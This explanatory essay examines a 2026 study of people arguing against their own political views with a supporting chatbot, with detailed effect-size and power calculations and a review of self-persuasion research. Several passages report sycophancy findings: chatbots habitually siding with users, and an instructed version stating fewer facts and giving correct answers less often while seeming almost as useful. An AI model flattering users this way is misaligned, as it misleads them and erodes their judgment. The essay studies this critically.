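# Why an AI that seems knowledgeable and supports your view may discourage you from reconsidering it

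## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Teachers and debate coaches have long had people argue against their own opinions as an exercise in open-mindedness, and researchers have begun to try the exercise with a chatbot as the opponent. In 2026 a group based at Saarland University in Germany tested this with 527 Americans. One topic was whether every US voter should have the option of voting by mail. In one version of the task, a participant who supports this option writes an essay alone against postal voting. In the other, a chatbot says it favours postal voting and challenges the participant to say what is wrong with it. For about a quarter of an hour, the participant raises objections and the chatbot fluently defends the view that the participant actually holds.

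Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, predicted that an AI partner would help people see the other side's perspective. But among people arguing against their own view, those who debated the chatbot reported understanding the other side less well than those who wrote alone. The researchers' explanation is that seeing "an apparently knowledgeable AI chatbot eloquently backing their true opinions" discouraged people from reconsidering those opinions, as they might have done by themselves. They added that argument may affect people differently when the partner is an AI rather than another human.

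Both ideas came after the results were known. Many good explanations start this way, but the data that suggested an explanation cannot also be used to test it, so most of the evidence for or against this one has to come from other studies.

### Three claims about agreement

"Reconsidering" here means treating one's view as open to revision, whether or not one ends up changing it. The Saarland explanation is chiefly that an agreeing chatbot removes an occasion to doubt. The chatbot could also make the supporter of postal voting more extreme, so that "agree" becomes "strongly agree", or leave the answer at "agree" but make the person surer that it is right. It could remove the occasion to doubt without having either of these effects.

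A lost occasion to doubt is hard to observe because the doubt never occurs. Suppose writing the essay alone would have moved our voter from "agree" to "not sure", but with the chatbot they stay at "agree". Anyone who compares the voter's answers before and after the chat will see no change and may conclude that the chatbot had no effect. The effect is visible only in a comparison with people who did the same exercise without the chatbot. So a study in which agreeing chatbots leave opinions unchanged does not refute the Saarland explanation, and a study in which they make opinions more extreme does not establish it.

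An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) illustrates the idea. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Some saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, and these sometimes contradicted the rule they had in mind. A sycophantic chatbot instead offers examples that fit the user's guess, so the user never sees a sequence that contradicts it. The chatbot doesn't have to praise the guess or argue for it. Participants who worked with an unmodified GPT model grew more confident over the rounds. In that task, seeing fewer contradictions went with greater confidence, although a number puzzle has a right answer in a way that postal voting does not.

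In another study, talking to a chatbot made people's choices less extreme but made them more certain of those choices. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 US adults a series of decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest a sum. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot that, by the researchers' measurements, tended to take their side. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after the chat than people who had no chat. Those who chatted also felt surer that their final choice was the best one for them, though they did not become surer of their initial leaning. People moved less from their leaning when the chatbot agreed with them more, and Conlon and Schwardmann remark that "an advisor's agreement may signal that no rethinking is needed".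 This is very close to the Saarland explanation, but it is based on a correlation, and conversations in which a chatbot agrees a lot may differ in other ways from those in which it does not.

### What the studies measure

Stance change is the simplest outcome. Researchers ask participants for their position on the issue before and after the task and record any change. In the Saarland experiment, a shift toward the opposing side counted as softening.

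Attitude certainty is how sure a person is that their position is correct. It can change while the position stays the same. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, describes an experiment in which Tormala and Petty asked people to argue against a persuasive message. Everyone read the same message, but the researchers described it to some as strong and to others as weak. Nobody's attitude moved toward the message, but those who thought they had resisted a strong message became more certain of their original view. A questionnaire measuring only their position would have missed this. Zhu and colleagues do not list certainty among their outcomes, so their experiment provides only indirect evidence about the claim that chatbots make people more certain.

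State empathy is how well a person reports understanding the other side's perspective during or just after the task. Trait empathy is the person's general disposition to take other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues cite a state empathy scale by the communication researcher Lijiang Shen. *Translation, psychometric assessment, and adaptation of the state empathy scale* reprints its items. Those about understanding include "I can see the character's point of view" and "The character's reactions to the situation are understandable". People rate each item from "not at all" to "completely".

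Such a score is self-reported, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measuring Empathy*, researchers have found no significant correlation between people's scores on empathy questionnaires and their accuracy about what others think and feel. People can also understand an opposing view without doubting their own. Someone who has just written a page against postal voting may well report seeing the opponents' point of view while supporting postal voting as firmly as before. The Saarland explanation is about reconsidering, but the finding that prompted it most directly is about empathy, so the explanation assumes a link between the two.

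Affective polarization means feeling colder toward political opponents than toward allies. *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* distinguishes it from polarization over policy, since hostility between groups can grow while their positions stay stable or become more moderate. Zhu and colleagues measured it as the difference between how a person rates people who share their view on the issue and how they rate people who oppose it. Other researchers use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth toward opponents from 0 to 100.

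These outcomes can change separately because they have different causes. A person may warm to opponents after learning that they have reasons for their view, without being persuaded by those reasons. In the Saarland data, people who argued their own side against an opposing chatbot warmed to their opponents more than people who argued the other side did. Changed positions on the issue could account for only about 15 percent of that difference.

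The outcomes can also last for different lengths of time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had students argue the side they opposed, some in writing and some in live debate with another student. Among the writers, animosity toward opponents dropped sharply right after the task and had largely returned about two weeks later, but their shift in stance remained. The writing groups had only 50 people in total, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a researcher who had measured only one of the two outcomes would have reached a quite different conclusion about what the exercise does.

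### Cohen's d

Studies in this field use different questionnaires with different scales, and researchers put the results on a common footing with Cohen's d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that essay writers average 2.8 on an empathy scale from 0 to 4, that chatbot users average 2.4, and that scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.8. Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation gives d = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as R-bloggers (2020) notes.

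Even with a medium effect (a d of 0.5), the two groups' scores overlap by about 80 percent, according to the formulas in Pearson's *Cohen's d effect size calculator*. If you pick an essay writer and a chatbot user at random, the essay writer has the higher score about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A difference of this size between groups therefore predicts little about any one person.

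The value of d also doesn't show how precisely a study has measured it. If the invented example had 30 essay writers and 230 chatbot users, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.5 would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, or from negligible to large. Adding more chatbot users would barely narrow this interval, because the small number of essay writers limits the precision. Zhu and colleagues had 58 essay writers in total, spread over both sides of the argument.

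When researchers measure changes within the same people, they divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. In the number puzzle, confidence among users of the unmodified GPT model rose by an average of 5.4 points, with a standard deviation of 22.7, so the result is 5.4 / 22.7 = 0.24. With a spread that wide, many users must have become less confident even though the average rose.

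A small d isn't necessarily disappointing in this field. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pools 77 attempts to reduce partisan animosity. The average attempt shifted feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks.

### Seeming to know, and agreeing by habit

The word "apparently" in "apparently knowledgeable" matters because participants can see that a chatbot is fluent, detailed and confident, but have little chance to check its claims while arguing about postal voting against the clock. The Saarland explanation needs only the appearance of knowledge. If people stop reconsidering because the chatbot seems to know its subject, they will stop even when it doesn't, though its reliability still determines whether they were right to be reassured.

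A chatbot can become less reliable while seeming almost as useful to its users. Conlon and Schwardmann tested a second version of their chatbot with an added instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning. This version mentioned fewer facts, and in tasks with a correct answer it gave that answer less often. Participants rated it only 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. Agreement may even make a chatbot seem more reliable. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people viewed chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

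It also matters why a chatbot agrees. Zhu and colleagues told their chatbot which side to take, but many chatbots side with users without being told to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy broadly as agreeing with users even when agreement is unwarranted. It notes that studies have used the word for different behaviors, from accepting a user's factual errors to endorsing their conduct in a quarrel.

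The habit is widespread. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 102 models, including the leading consumer products of September 2026, the same opening messages, and every model offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. In their main experiment, about 62 percent of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent when the chatbot had the added instruction.

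The Saarland chatbot was not sycophantic in this sense. Participants argued against their own opinion for the exercise, and the chatbot defended that opinion by contradicting the arguments they typed. A sycophantic chatbot might well have drifted toward the typed arguments, since those were what the user appeared to believe. So a result about this chatbot does not automatically apply to someone who tells a chatbot their sincere opinion and hears that they are right.

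### Three comparisons

What one can conclude about an agreeing chatbot depends on what researchers set beside it.

The Saarland explanation rests on comparing people who talked with an AI to people who had no partner. Only such a comparison can reveal whether the AI took away a chance to doubt, because it shows what people do on their own. But writing an essay alone differs from a chat in more than the absence of an AI, since the writer also faces no rebuttals and can follow a thought to its end. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a back-and-forth exchange. Their data don't rule out that any articulate opponent would have discouraged reconsidering just as much.

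Showing that the AI in particular is responsible requires comparing it with a human partner. Walter (2025) made this comparison for persuasion in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, testing a chatbot against human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. The Saarland experiment had no human partners; for the postal-voting case, the equivalent would be a human who defends the participant's real opinion through the same chat window.

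The remaining comparison is between an AI that supports people's views and one that opposes them. A difference in their effects can come from either one. The supporting AI may have made people more certain, or it may have done nothing while the opposing AI made people doubt. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a third group that has a neutral conversation. For instance, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* used GPT-4 to try to strengthen some people's views, to try to weaken others', and to talk to the rest about something other than politics.

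In the Saarland experiment, participants who argue for their own view face a chatbot that opposes it, while those who argue against their own view face one that supports it. Any difference between the two groups may therefore come from what the chatbot wrote or from what the participants had to write themselves.

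## The 2026 experiment behind the explanation

The Saarland experiment ran online in two sessions, two weeks apart. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), another version of the paper quoted above, reports that the researchers recruited American Republicans and Democrats through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They set quotas so that the sample would resemble the US population. The advertisement presented the work as data collection for AI training, and participants learned only afterwards that the researchers wanted to see whether their attitudes had changed. People who know this beforehand may give the answers they think the researchers want.

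### Who argued what

In the first session, 469 people argued with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and 58 wrote an essay. After surveying everyone's political attitudes, the researchers gave each person one of four topics: postal voting, the health policies of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, trade unions, or drilling for oil and gas.

The chatbot task was a role-playing game. Participants imagined a party where an outspoken acquaintance announces an opinion, and they were asked to take the opposite position. The acquaintance's opinion therefore determined which side each participant argued.

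It is easy to lose track of who is on which side, so here are the four tasks as a supporter of postal voting would have met them:

| Task | The participant argues | The chatbot argues | Who supplies the case against postal voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own side, with AI | for postal voting | against it | the chatbot |
| Own side, essay | for postal voting | (no chatbot) | nobody |
| Other side, with AI | against postal voting | for it | the participant |
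| Other side, essay | against postal voting | (no chatbot) | the participant |

The Saarland explanation comes from comparing the two bottom rows. People in both rows argue against their own opinion, but only those with a chatbot get an answer.

The chatbot opened with a provocative statement of its position. The participant presented an argument, responded to the chatbot's answer and wrapped up. They could then repeat these steps on other aspects of the topic, for up to three rounds. If a participant typed only a few vague words, the chatbot asked for more, and if they kept disengaging, it ended the conversation early. At the end, the chatbot commented on the merits of the participant's arguments and gave the participant a question to reflect on. The median conversation lasted 16.3 minutes.

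The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner. In a debate, it used phrases like "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In a discussion, it used phrases like "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground without giving up its position. Some participants could also earn £1 by changing the chatbot's mind in a debate or by showing it its blind spots in a discussion. With two sides, two manners, and a bonus or no bonus, there were eight versions of the chatbot task, with about 59 people in each.

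Fourteen days later, participants could return for the same version of the task on a new topic, such as the war in Ukraine or expanding the Supreme Court. Of the original 527 people, 350 completed the second session.

### What the researchers found

Zhu and colleagues expected people to benefit more from arguing the other side than from arguing their own, as studies of classroom debates had suggested. But among chatbot users, those who argued their own side warmed more to their opponents (d = 0.21) and moved further toward the opposing position (d = 0.20). They had spent a quarter of an hour reading a fluent case against their opinion, and the simplest explanation is that it persuaded some of them.

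The comparison with essay writers also gave different results for the two sides. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI partner had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Own side: AI compared with essay | Other side: AI compared with essay |
|---|---|---|
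| State empathy | higher with AI (d = 0.74, p < 0.001) | lower with AI (d = 0.53, p = 0.024) |
| Stance change toward the other side | more with AI (d = 0.43, p = 0.017) | no greater with AI |
| Warming toward opponents | somewhat more with AI (d = 0.33, p = 0.058) | no greater with AI (d = 0.08, p = 0.681) |

Among people arguing their own side, those with an AI partner mostly had better outcomes than those who wrote an essay, but their support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay writers' (d = 0.35). Improvement was hard to detect on that measure because 44 percent of the answers before the task were already at the top of the scale. The warmer feelings did not last. When these participants returned two weeks later and turned to a new topic, the gap between their ratings of allies and opponents had reopened.

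The lower state empathy in the top right cell, for people arguing the other side, prompted the Saarland explanation. Zhu and colleagues do not list the groups' average empathy scores, but the differences they report allow a rough reconstruction of where the four groups stood relative to one another. If the people who defended their own view in an essay are set at zero, those who defended it against the chatbot scored 0.74. Among chatbot users, the two sides differed little. A p-value of 0.053 with about 235 people on each side implies a gap of just under 0.2, so those who argued the other side against the chatbot scored about 0.56. The essay writers who argued the other side scored 0.53 higher than that, at roughly 1.1.

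The gap is widest between the two groups of essay writers, with both groups of chatbot users in between. This order could arise even if nobody was discouraged. Someone writing an essay in favour of postal voting never has to think about the case against it, while someone writing an essay against it spends nearly all their time on that case. In a chat, both cases come up, whichever side the participant takes. Spending half the time on their own side's arguments may simply leave participants less time to understand the other side.

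The stance results bear more directly on the explanation because they measure how far people's opinions actually moved. If the chatbot's support had stopped people from reconsidering, the solitary writers should have moved further from their original opinions than the chatbot users did. Zhu and colleagues report that the chatbot users did not move more than the solitary writers, but they do not report that the chatbot users moved significantly less. The stance results therefore do not clearly confirm the finding about empathy.

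### Manner, money and the second session

Among people arguing the other side, those who had a discussion with the chatbot warmed more to their opponents (d = 0.26) and reported more state empathy (d = 0.27) than those who had a debate with it. Since the researchers gave both formats equal weight, empathy must have been lower than with the essay by about 0.4 for discussions and nearly 0.7 for debates.

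Offering a bonus had a similar effect on state empathy (d = 0.28) but did not make people feel warmer toward their opponents. The same model defended the participant's real opinion with or without the bonus and in both formats, so its support alone cannot explain these differences. People offered money may have tried harder to build the opposing case. The discussion format fits the Saarland explanation a little better, because a chatbot that asks what it is missing may seem less authoritative than one that argues to win.

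Between the sessions, trait empathy scores rose slightly among people who had argued the other side against the chatbot (by 0.58 points, or 0.17 standard deviations of the individual changes). Zhu and colleagues suggest that these people kept thinking about their own arguments after their memory of the chatbot's replies had faded, which would mean that the discouragement was temporary. Psychologists call this pattern a sleeper effect.

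But this result was exploratory. A third of the participants did not return for the second session, and those who did may have been more reflective. Too few of the people who wrote essays alone returned to show whether they had the same rise. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, trait empathy did not change significantly on either side.

### The missing measure of expertise

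The explanation attributes the result to the chatbot's apparent knowledge, which the experiment did not vary. All 469 chatbot users talked to the same model, and Zhu and colleagues report no measure of how knowledgeable people thought it was. The 15 percent figure given earlier comes from their mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They used stance change as that step, but could have run a similar analysis for perceived knowledge if they had measured it.

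Some features of the task may even have made the chatbot seem less expert. It played an outspoken acquaintance at a party, someone participants had no obvious reason to defer to on election law. The advertisement also mentioned data for AI training, so participants had reason to think the AI was supposed to learn from them.

Seeming knowledgeable is also hard to separate from having good arguments. Suppose our supporter of postal voting raises the objection that mailed ballots invite fraud, and the chatbot replies with a convincing account of how officials check signatures. The supporter may keep their view because the reply answered the objection, as it would have if a stranger had written it. The reply still discourages them from reconsidering, but not because they are deferring to an expert.

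The finding about empathy is also statistically fragile. Zhu and colleagues had named state empathy as an outcome in advance, but they compared AI users with essay writers on at least five outcomes and on two sides of the argument, and they report no adjustment of the p-values for the number of tests. Even if the AI partner had no effect on anything, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40 percent of the time. The simplest correction, multiplying each p-value by ten, raises the other-side result for empathy from 0.024 to 0.24, while the own-side result (p < 0.001) stays below 0.01.

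The researchers removed 27 percent of the completed submissions from the first session after quality checks, and 17.3 percent of participants did not argue the side they were supposed to. Keeping such people in the analysis blurs the contrast between the sides. But removing them may leave groups that differ in more than the task, because people who fail to argue against themselves probably differ from those who fail to write an essay in their own favour.

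### Other reasons the essay writers may have done better

An essay writer can stay with an argument until it begins to seem plausible. The chatbot interrupted this process by design. People made a point, read a rebuttal, answered it, wrapped up and moved to another aspect of the topic. Someone starting to half believe an argument against postal voting may lose the thread when a reply arrives. The reply would interrupt them just as much if it showed little knowledge of the topic.

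The chatbot task also took more mental effort, which chatbot users rated at 7.02 on average and essay writers at 6.41, on a scale from 1 to 9. These averages combine people arguing for and against their own view, so they do not show how hard it was to argue against one's own view while a fluent chatbot argued back. If people were too busy keeping up to think about what they were typing, a reward for effort might help, which is consistent with the bonus's effect on state empathy.

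The chatbot's opening provocation may also have annoyed people. In a larger experiment on tone, described by the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-4 wrote counterarguments to the political views of 3,303 people in the US and Britain, and the researchers varied whether the replies were, for example, respectful or sarcastic. According to the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025), adjusting a few such elements made the conversations considerably better, but a better tone did not necessarily change anyone's attitudes. Provocation could therefore have made Saarland participants feel they understood the other side less well while making little difference to their positions, which is roughly the pattern in the data.

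All of these accounts must also fit the results for people who defended their own view. Those who did so against the chatbot also faced interruptions, extra effort and a provocative opening, yet they reported much more empathy than those who did so in an essay. That doesn't rule the accounts out, because the people using the chatbot were also reading the other side's arguments for the first time, and the benefit of that may have outweighed everything else.

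A study with human partners gives some reason to suspect that the back-and-forth format limits opinion change. For the student debates mentioned earlier, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, paired students who held the same opinion and had one of them argue against it. The other student sincerely defended the shared opinion, a role comparable to the Saarland chatbot's. The students who pretended to disagree moved 0.61 standard deviations toward the view they were arguing for, compared with 0.91 for students who only wrote an essay for it.

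Their partners were fellow students with no particular claim to expertise. Gamba and colleagues suggest that live debate uses up attention because students have to follow a partner's arguments, compose replies and manage how they come across. But the comparison between debates and essays is weak. They ran the debates in one year and the essays in the next, so students were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Only about 25 students wrote against their own view, and the uncertainty intervals around the two figures overlap.

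*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tested a chatbot that conducts a Socratic dialogue, prompting people to spell out the arguments for their position. On a proposal to regulate guns on mental health grounds, people with extreme positions moderated them more after this dialogue than after reflective writing. The task was different because they were not arguing against their own position. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any conversation gets in the way of reconsidering. Perhaps it matters more that the Saarland chatbot argued for one side.

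### How much 58 essay writers can show

Zhu and colleagues planned their sample mainly to compare versions of the chatbot task, and they acknowledge that it was too small for strong claims about the effect of having an AI partner at all. Readers can calculate the smallest effect the study could have detected.

They give only the total of 58 essay writers, so assume that half of them, 29, argued the other side. About 235 chatbot users did the same. The standard error of d is the typical amount by which d would vary from one repetition of the experiment to the next because of who happened to take part. It is approximately

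SE = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = √(1/29 + 1/235) ≈ 0.197

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Formula for the standard error of a Cohen's d* has extra terms that depend on d itself, but for d = 0.53 they raise the answer only to 0.199.

A result is significant at the usual threshold if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all repetitions would fall short. For 80 percent of them to succeed, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in all. The statistician Andrew Gelman uses the same figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). So the smallest effect that the experiment would have found 80 percent of the time is

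2.8 × 0.197 ≈ 0.55

This is more than a medium effect, and larger than the 0.53 difference Zhu and colleagues found. If they had split the same 264 people equally between the chatbot and the essay, the smallest such effect would have been about 0.34.

The actual standard errors depend on the researchers' statistical model, but one can estimate them from the published results. A d of 0.53 with a p-value of 0.024 implies a standard error of about 0.24, slightly larger than the approximation. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 0.07 to 0.99, so the true shortfall in empathy could be trivial or very large.

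Another reason to expect the true effect to be smaller than 0.53 is that a study too small to detect an effect reliably reaches significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect. If the chatbot lowered empathy by 0.3, then with a standard error of 0.197, about one in three repetitions of the study would produce a significant result, and those significant results would average about 0.52. The Saarland group's 0.53 is therefore about what we would expect to see published if the true effect were only 0.3.

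The results that were not significant are also imprecise. Among people arguing the other side, warming toward opponents differed by only 0.08 between the chatbot and the essay, but the interval around that figure extends nearly 0.4 in each direction. The chatbot may have made people noticeably colder than the essay did, or somewhat warmer, and an experiment of this size could easily have missed the difference.

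The Saarland data give strong evidence that an AI partner is better for empathy when it opposes people's views than when it supports them. An AI partner raised empathy by 0.74 when it opposed their views and lowered empathy by 0.53 when it supported them. Statisticians call the difference between these effects an interaction. Here it is 1.27, which is almost four standard errors from zero even with a cautious estimate of the standard error. The data give much weaker evidence that a supporting AI is worse than no partner, and the explanation depends on that claim.

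For stance change, even the interaction is uncertain. The AI partner's advantage over the essay was significant on one side and not on the other. This doesn't show that the AI partner worked on only one side, because a significant and a non-significant effect can be nearly the same size. To show that the effects differ, one has to test the difference itself. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists inferring a difference without this test among the reasons why so many small studies appear to find interactions.

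### The missing experiment

A proper test of the Saarland explanation would vary three things: whether people have an AI partner, a human partner or none; whether the partner supports or opposes their real opinion; and whether the partner appears to be an expert. People with no partner would write an essay for one side or the other. That makes ten groups, four with an AI, four with a human and two writing alone.

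Researchers could vary apparent expertise without changing the arguments by telling some participants that the chatbot is a specialist system trained on election research and telling others that the same chatbot is a basic model that often gets facts wrong. Human partners could introduce themselves as election officials or as fellow participants. If the Saarland explanation is right, our supporter of postal voting should reconsider less when the partner who defends postal voting seems to be an expert. If interruptions or workload are the cause, the description should make no difference, and people who write alone should still reconsider more than those who had a partner. If argument works differently with an AI, the effect of apparent expertise should differ between AI and human partners.

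Human partners also type more slowly than chatbots and write less, so any difference between AI and human partners might come from the amount of text. In one of the studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), some participants talked to an AI that was limited to messages of human length, written at human speed. The same restriction would help here. Some of the solitary writers could also receive neutral requests to elaborate at the moments when a partner would have replied, which would show the effect of interruption without opposition. The researchers would need to ask about doubts and certainty as well as empathy.

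The missing experiment would have to be large. Suppose the aim is to detect a small difference of 0.2 between two groups of equal size, such as people whose supportive AI partner seems expert and people whose supportive AI partner doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392

or about 390. To find out whether that difference is specific to AI, the researchers have to compare it with the corresponding difference for human partners. This is a two-by-two interaction, and its estimate combines the random error of four groups. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes

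n = 4 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 784

people in each group, or about 3,100 in total.

Even this may be optimistic. An interaction of 0.2 would mean, for example, that apparent expertise lowers reconsidering by 0.2 when the partner is an AI and has no effect when the partner is human. But people probably defer to human experts too. If apparent expertise in a human partner lowered reconsidering by 0.1, the interaction would be only 0.1, and the experiment would need four times as many people, about 12,500. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, an article in a psychology methods journal, distinguishes 12 types of interaction because the required sample size depends so much on the interaction's shape.

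The "16 times" in Gelman's title comes from the same arithmetic. An interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect estimated from the same people, and Gelman assumes that it is typically half as large. That makes it four times harder to tell from zero, so it needs 4² = 16 times the sample. In a 2023 follow-up with the same title, Gelman stresses that this ratio is only a default assumption and that some interactions are as large as the average effect or larger. If an interaction is half the size of the average effect, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting the interaction.

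With 784 people in each of its ten groups, the full design would need about 7,800 participants. A version in which everyone argues against their own opinion would need only five groups: four with a partner, who is either an AI or a human and either seems expert or doesn't, and one in which people write an essay alone. That version would need about 3,900 people, slightly fewer than the 4,055 in the studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

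## What arguing against yourself does, alone and against a partner who answers

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to argue for positions they reject, and have often found that the participants' opinions changed afterwards. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, which is attitude change caused by arguments that a person produces rather than receives. The Saarland explanation assumes that the people who wrote alone were persuading themselves and that the chatbot interfered. To judge this explanation, we need to know how self-persuasion works and which parts of it a partner's answers could disrupt.

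### How people talk themselves round

Suppose our supporter of postal voting is assigned to write against it. They have to search their memory for reasons to oppose it. They may recall a story about ballots that arrived too late to count, which they would never bring up in an ordinary argument. During this search, nearly everything that comes to mind counts against their own view.

People arguing against their own view then choose among the reasons they have found by their own standards. Someone who likes postal voting because it makes voting easier may skip the usual warnings about fraud and write instead that election offices reject some mailed ballots over signatures, so some people who believe they have voted have not. An opponent trying to persuade them might never have thought of this. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, lists such "hand-tailoring"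 among the proposed reasons why arguing the other side changes people's opinions, since people may be able to build a case that suits their own beliefs uniquely well. The paper does not test this directly.

*Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 2,734 people had to come up with arguments for a view they opposed. Those who imagined themselves as someone who holds that view came up with arguments that clashed with their own values, and they became less open to the view and changed their attitudes less. The effect was weaker when the imagined person otherwise shared the participant's values.

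Someone writing alone also has nobody to resist. People tend to look for flaws in what they hear when they know that someone is trying to change their mind, but they have less reason to look for flaws in what they wrote themselves.

Some of the change happens before people start writing. Greenwald asked 50 students whether college should offer a general education or prepare people for a particular career, and told each student which side to defend in an essay. Before writing, the students judged whether ten statements about the issue were valid. Greenwald scored each student's judgments from −10 to +10, depending on which side the judgments favoured.

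| What the students expected to do | Gap between the two camps' average scores |
|---|---|
| Defend their own view | 7.95 |
| Write nothing (48 further students) | 5.44 |
| Argue the other side | 1.70 |

The students with no essay to write accepted more statements that supported their own view than statements that opposed it, as people usually do. Among those who expected to argue the other side, this bias was too small to detect statistically. Their opinions also shifted somewhat toward their assigned side, even though they never wrote the essays. Greenwald tested the group with no essay later, so students were not randomly assigned to it, and the comparison with them is less reliable than the other results.

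Everyone in the Saarland experiment who argued the other side received this kind of assignment, with or without a chatbot. If Greenwald's result carries over, both groups started out unusually fair-minded, and the difference between them arose during the exchange. But Greenwald suspected that people are this fair-minded only toward information that is new to them. On familiar issues they already have objections ready, and many Americans have heard the arguments about postal voting for years.

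### Thinking up reasons or justifying what one has said

Irving Janis and Bert King published the best-known early experiments on arguing against your own view in 1954 and 1956. According to PsyBlog's *How To Encourage People To Change Their Own Minds*, one participant gave a talk while two others listened, and then a listener gave a talk on a different topic. People who improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with moved toward that view more than people who listened to the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the improvisers convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and inventing new arguments for it.

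Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, proposed a different cause. A person who believes one thing and has said the opposite holds two thoughts that don't fit together, and this is uncomfortable. Leon Festinger called the discomfort dissonance. Good reasons for having said it, such as a large payment, make it easier to bear. If D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with the statement and C is the sum of those that fit it, the total dissonance depends on

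D / (D + C)

In an invented example where D is 1, someone with hardly any reason to say what they said might have a C of 0.25, which gives 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. A big payment might raise C to 4, which gives 1 / 5 = 0.2. People can get rid of the discomfort by starting to believe what they said, so the theory predicts that they change their opinions more when they are paid less.

Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. They then hired some of the students, for $1 or $20, to tell the next participant, who was actually working for the researchers, that the tasks were fun. Later an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Students who were not hired averaged −0.45, those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35, with 20 students in each group.

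Working harder to improvise a better case doesn't explain why the $1 students convinced themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know what each student had earned scored them. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, including persuasiveness.

This shows that people can change their opinions without inventing better arguments. It doesn't show that inventing arguments has no effect. The students had little opportunity to invent any, because the researchers gave them a sheet of phrases to work from, such as "it was very interesting".

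Dissonance probably mattered little at Saarland. People did not choose their side, the task was a role-playing game, and Zhu and colleagues paid them about £18 an hour, so they had good reasons for saying things they didn't believe. Greenwald made a similar point about the Ohio students, who didn't choose their side either. Dissonance theory would also predict that an extra bonus reduces the effect of arguing against oneself, but at Saarland the bonus was associated with higher state empathy. Searching for reasons is therefore the more likely cause of whatever people gained from writing alone.

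### Whose arguments, for whom, and how hard to find

Inventing arguments takes effort, and people might value a position more just because they have worked for it. Miller and Wozniak (2001), in *Counter-Attitudinal Advocacy*, tried to separate the effect of inventing arguments from the effect of effort. They had 60 psychology students write essays against their own beliefs about subliminal persuasion. Some summarised the arguments they found most effective, while others outlined arguments that someone else had presented. Zhu and colleagues cite this study among their evidence that self-generated arguments change attitudes more strongly and durably than arguments received from others. *Counterattitudinal Advocacy as a Means of Enhancing Instructional Effectiveness*, an earlier study by Miller, Wozniak and colleagues, similarly found that students gave up mistaken beliefs about psychology more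 readily after writing an essay against them than after reading one or having ordinary lessons.

*Self-Generated Persuasion* (Briñol, McCaslin and Petty, 2012) found across four studies that people arguing against their own view changed it more when they were trying to convince themselves than when they were trying to convince someone else. When they argued for their own view, the pattern reversed. The researchers attributed both results to effort, since people try harder when they expect their audience to be hard to convince, and people arguing against their own view are themselves hard to convince.

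Participants in the Saarland chat addressed their arguments to the chatbot, and some could earn money by changing its position. Essay writers had no such audience, so they may have been freer to ask whether their arguments convinced them personally. This difference could lower self-persuasion in the chat even if the chatbot's replies were unintelligent. However, Briñol and colleagues did not study chatbots, and nobody asked the Saarland essay writers whom they had in mind.

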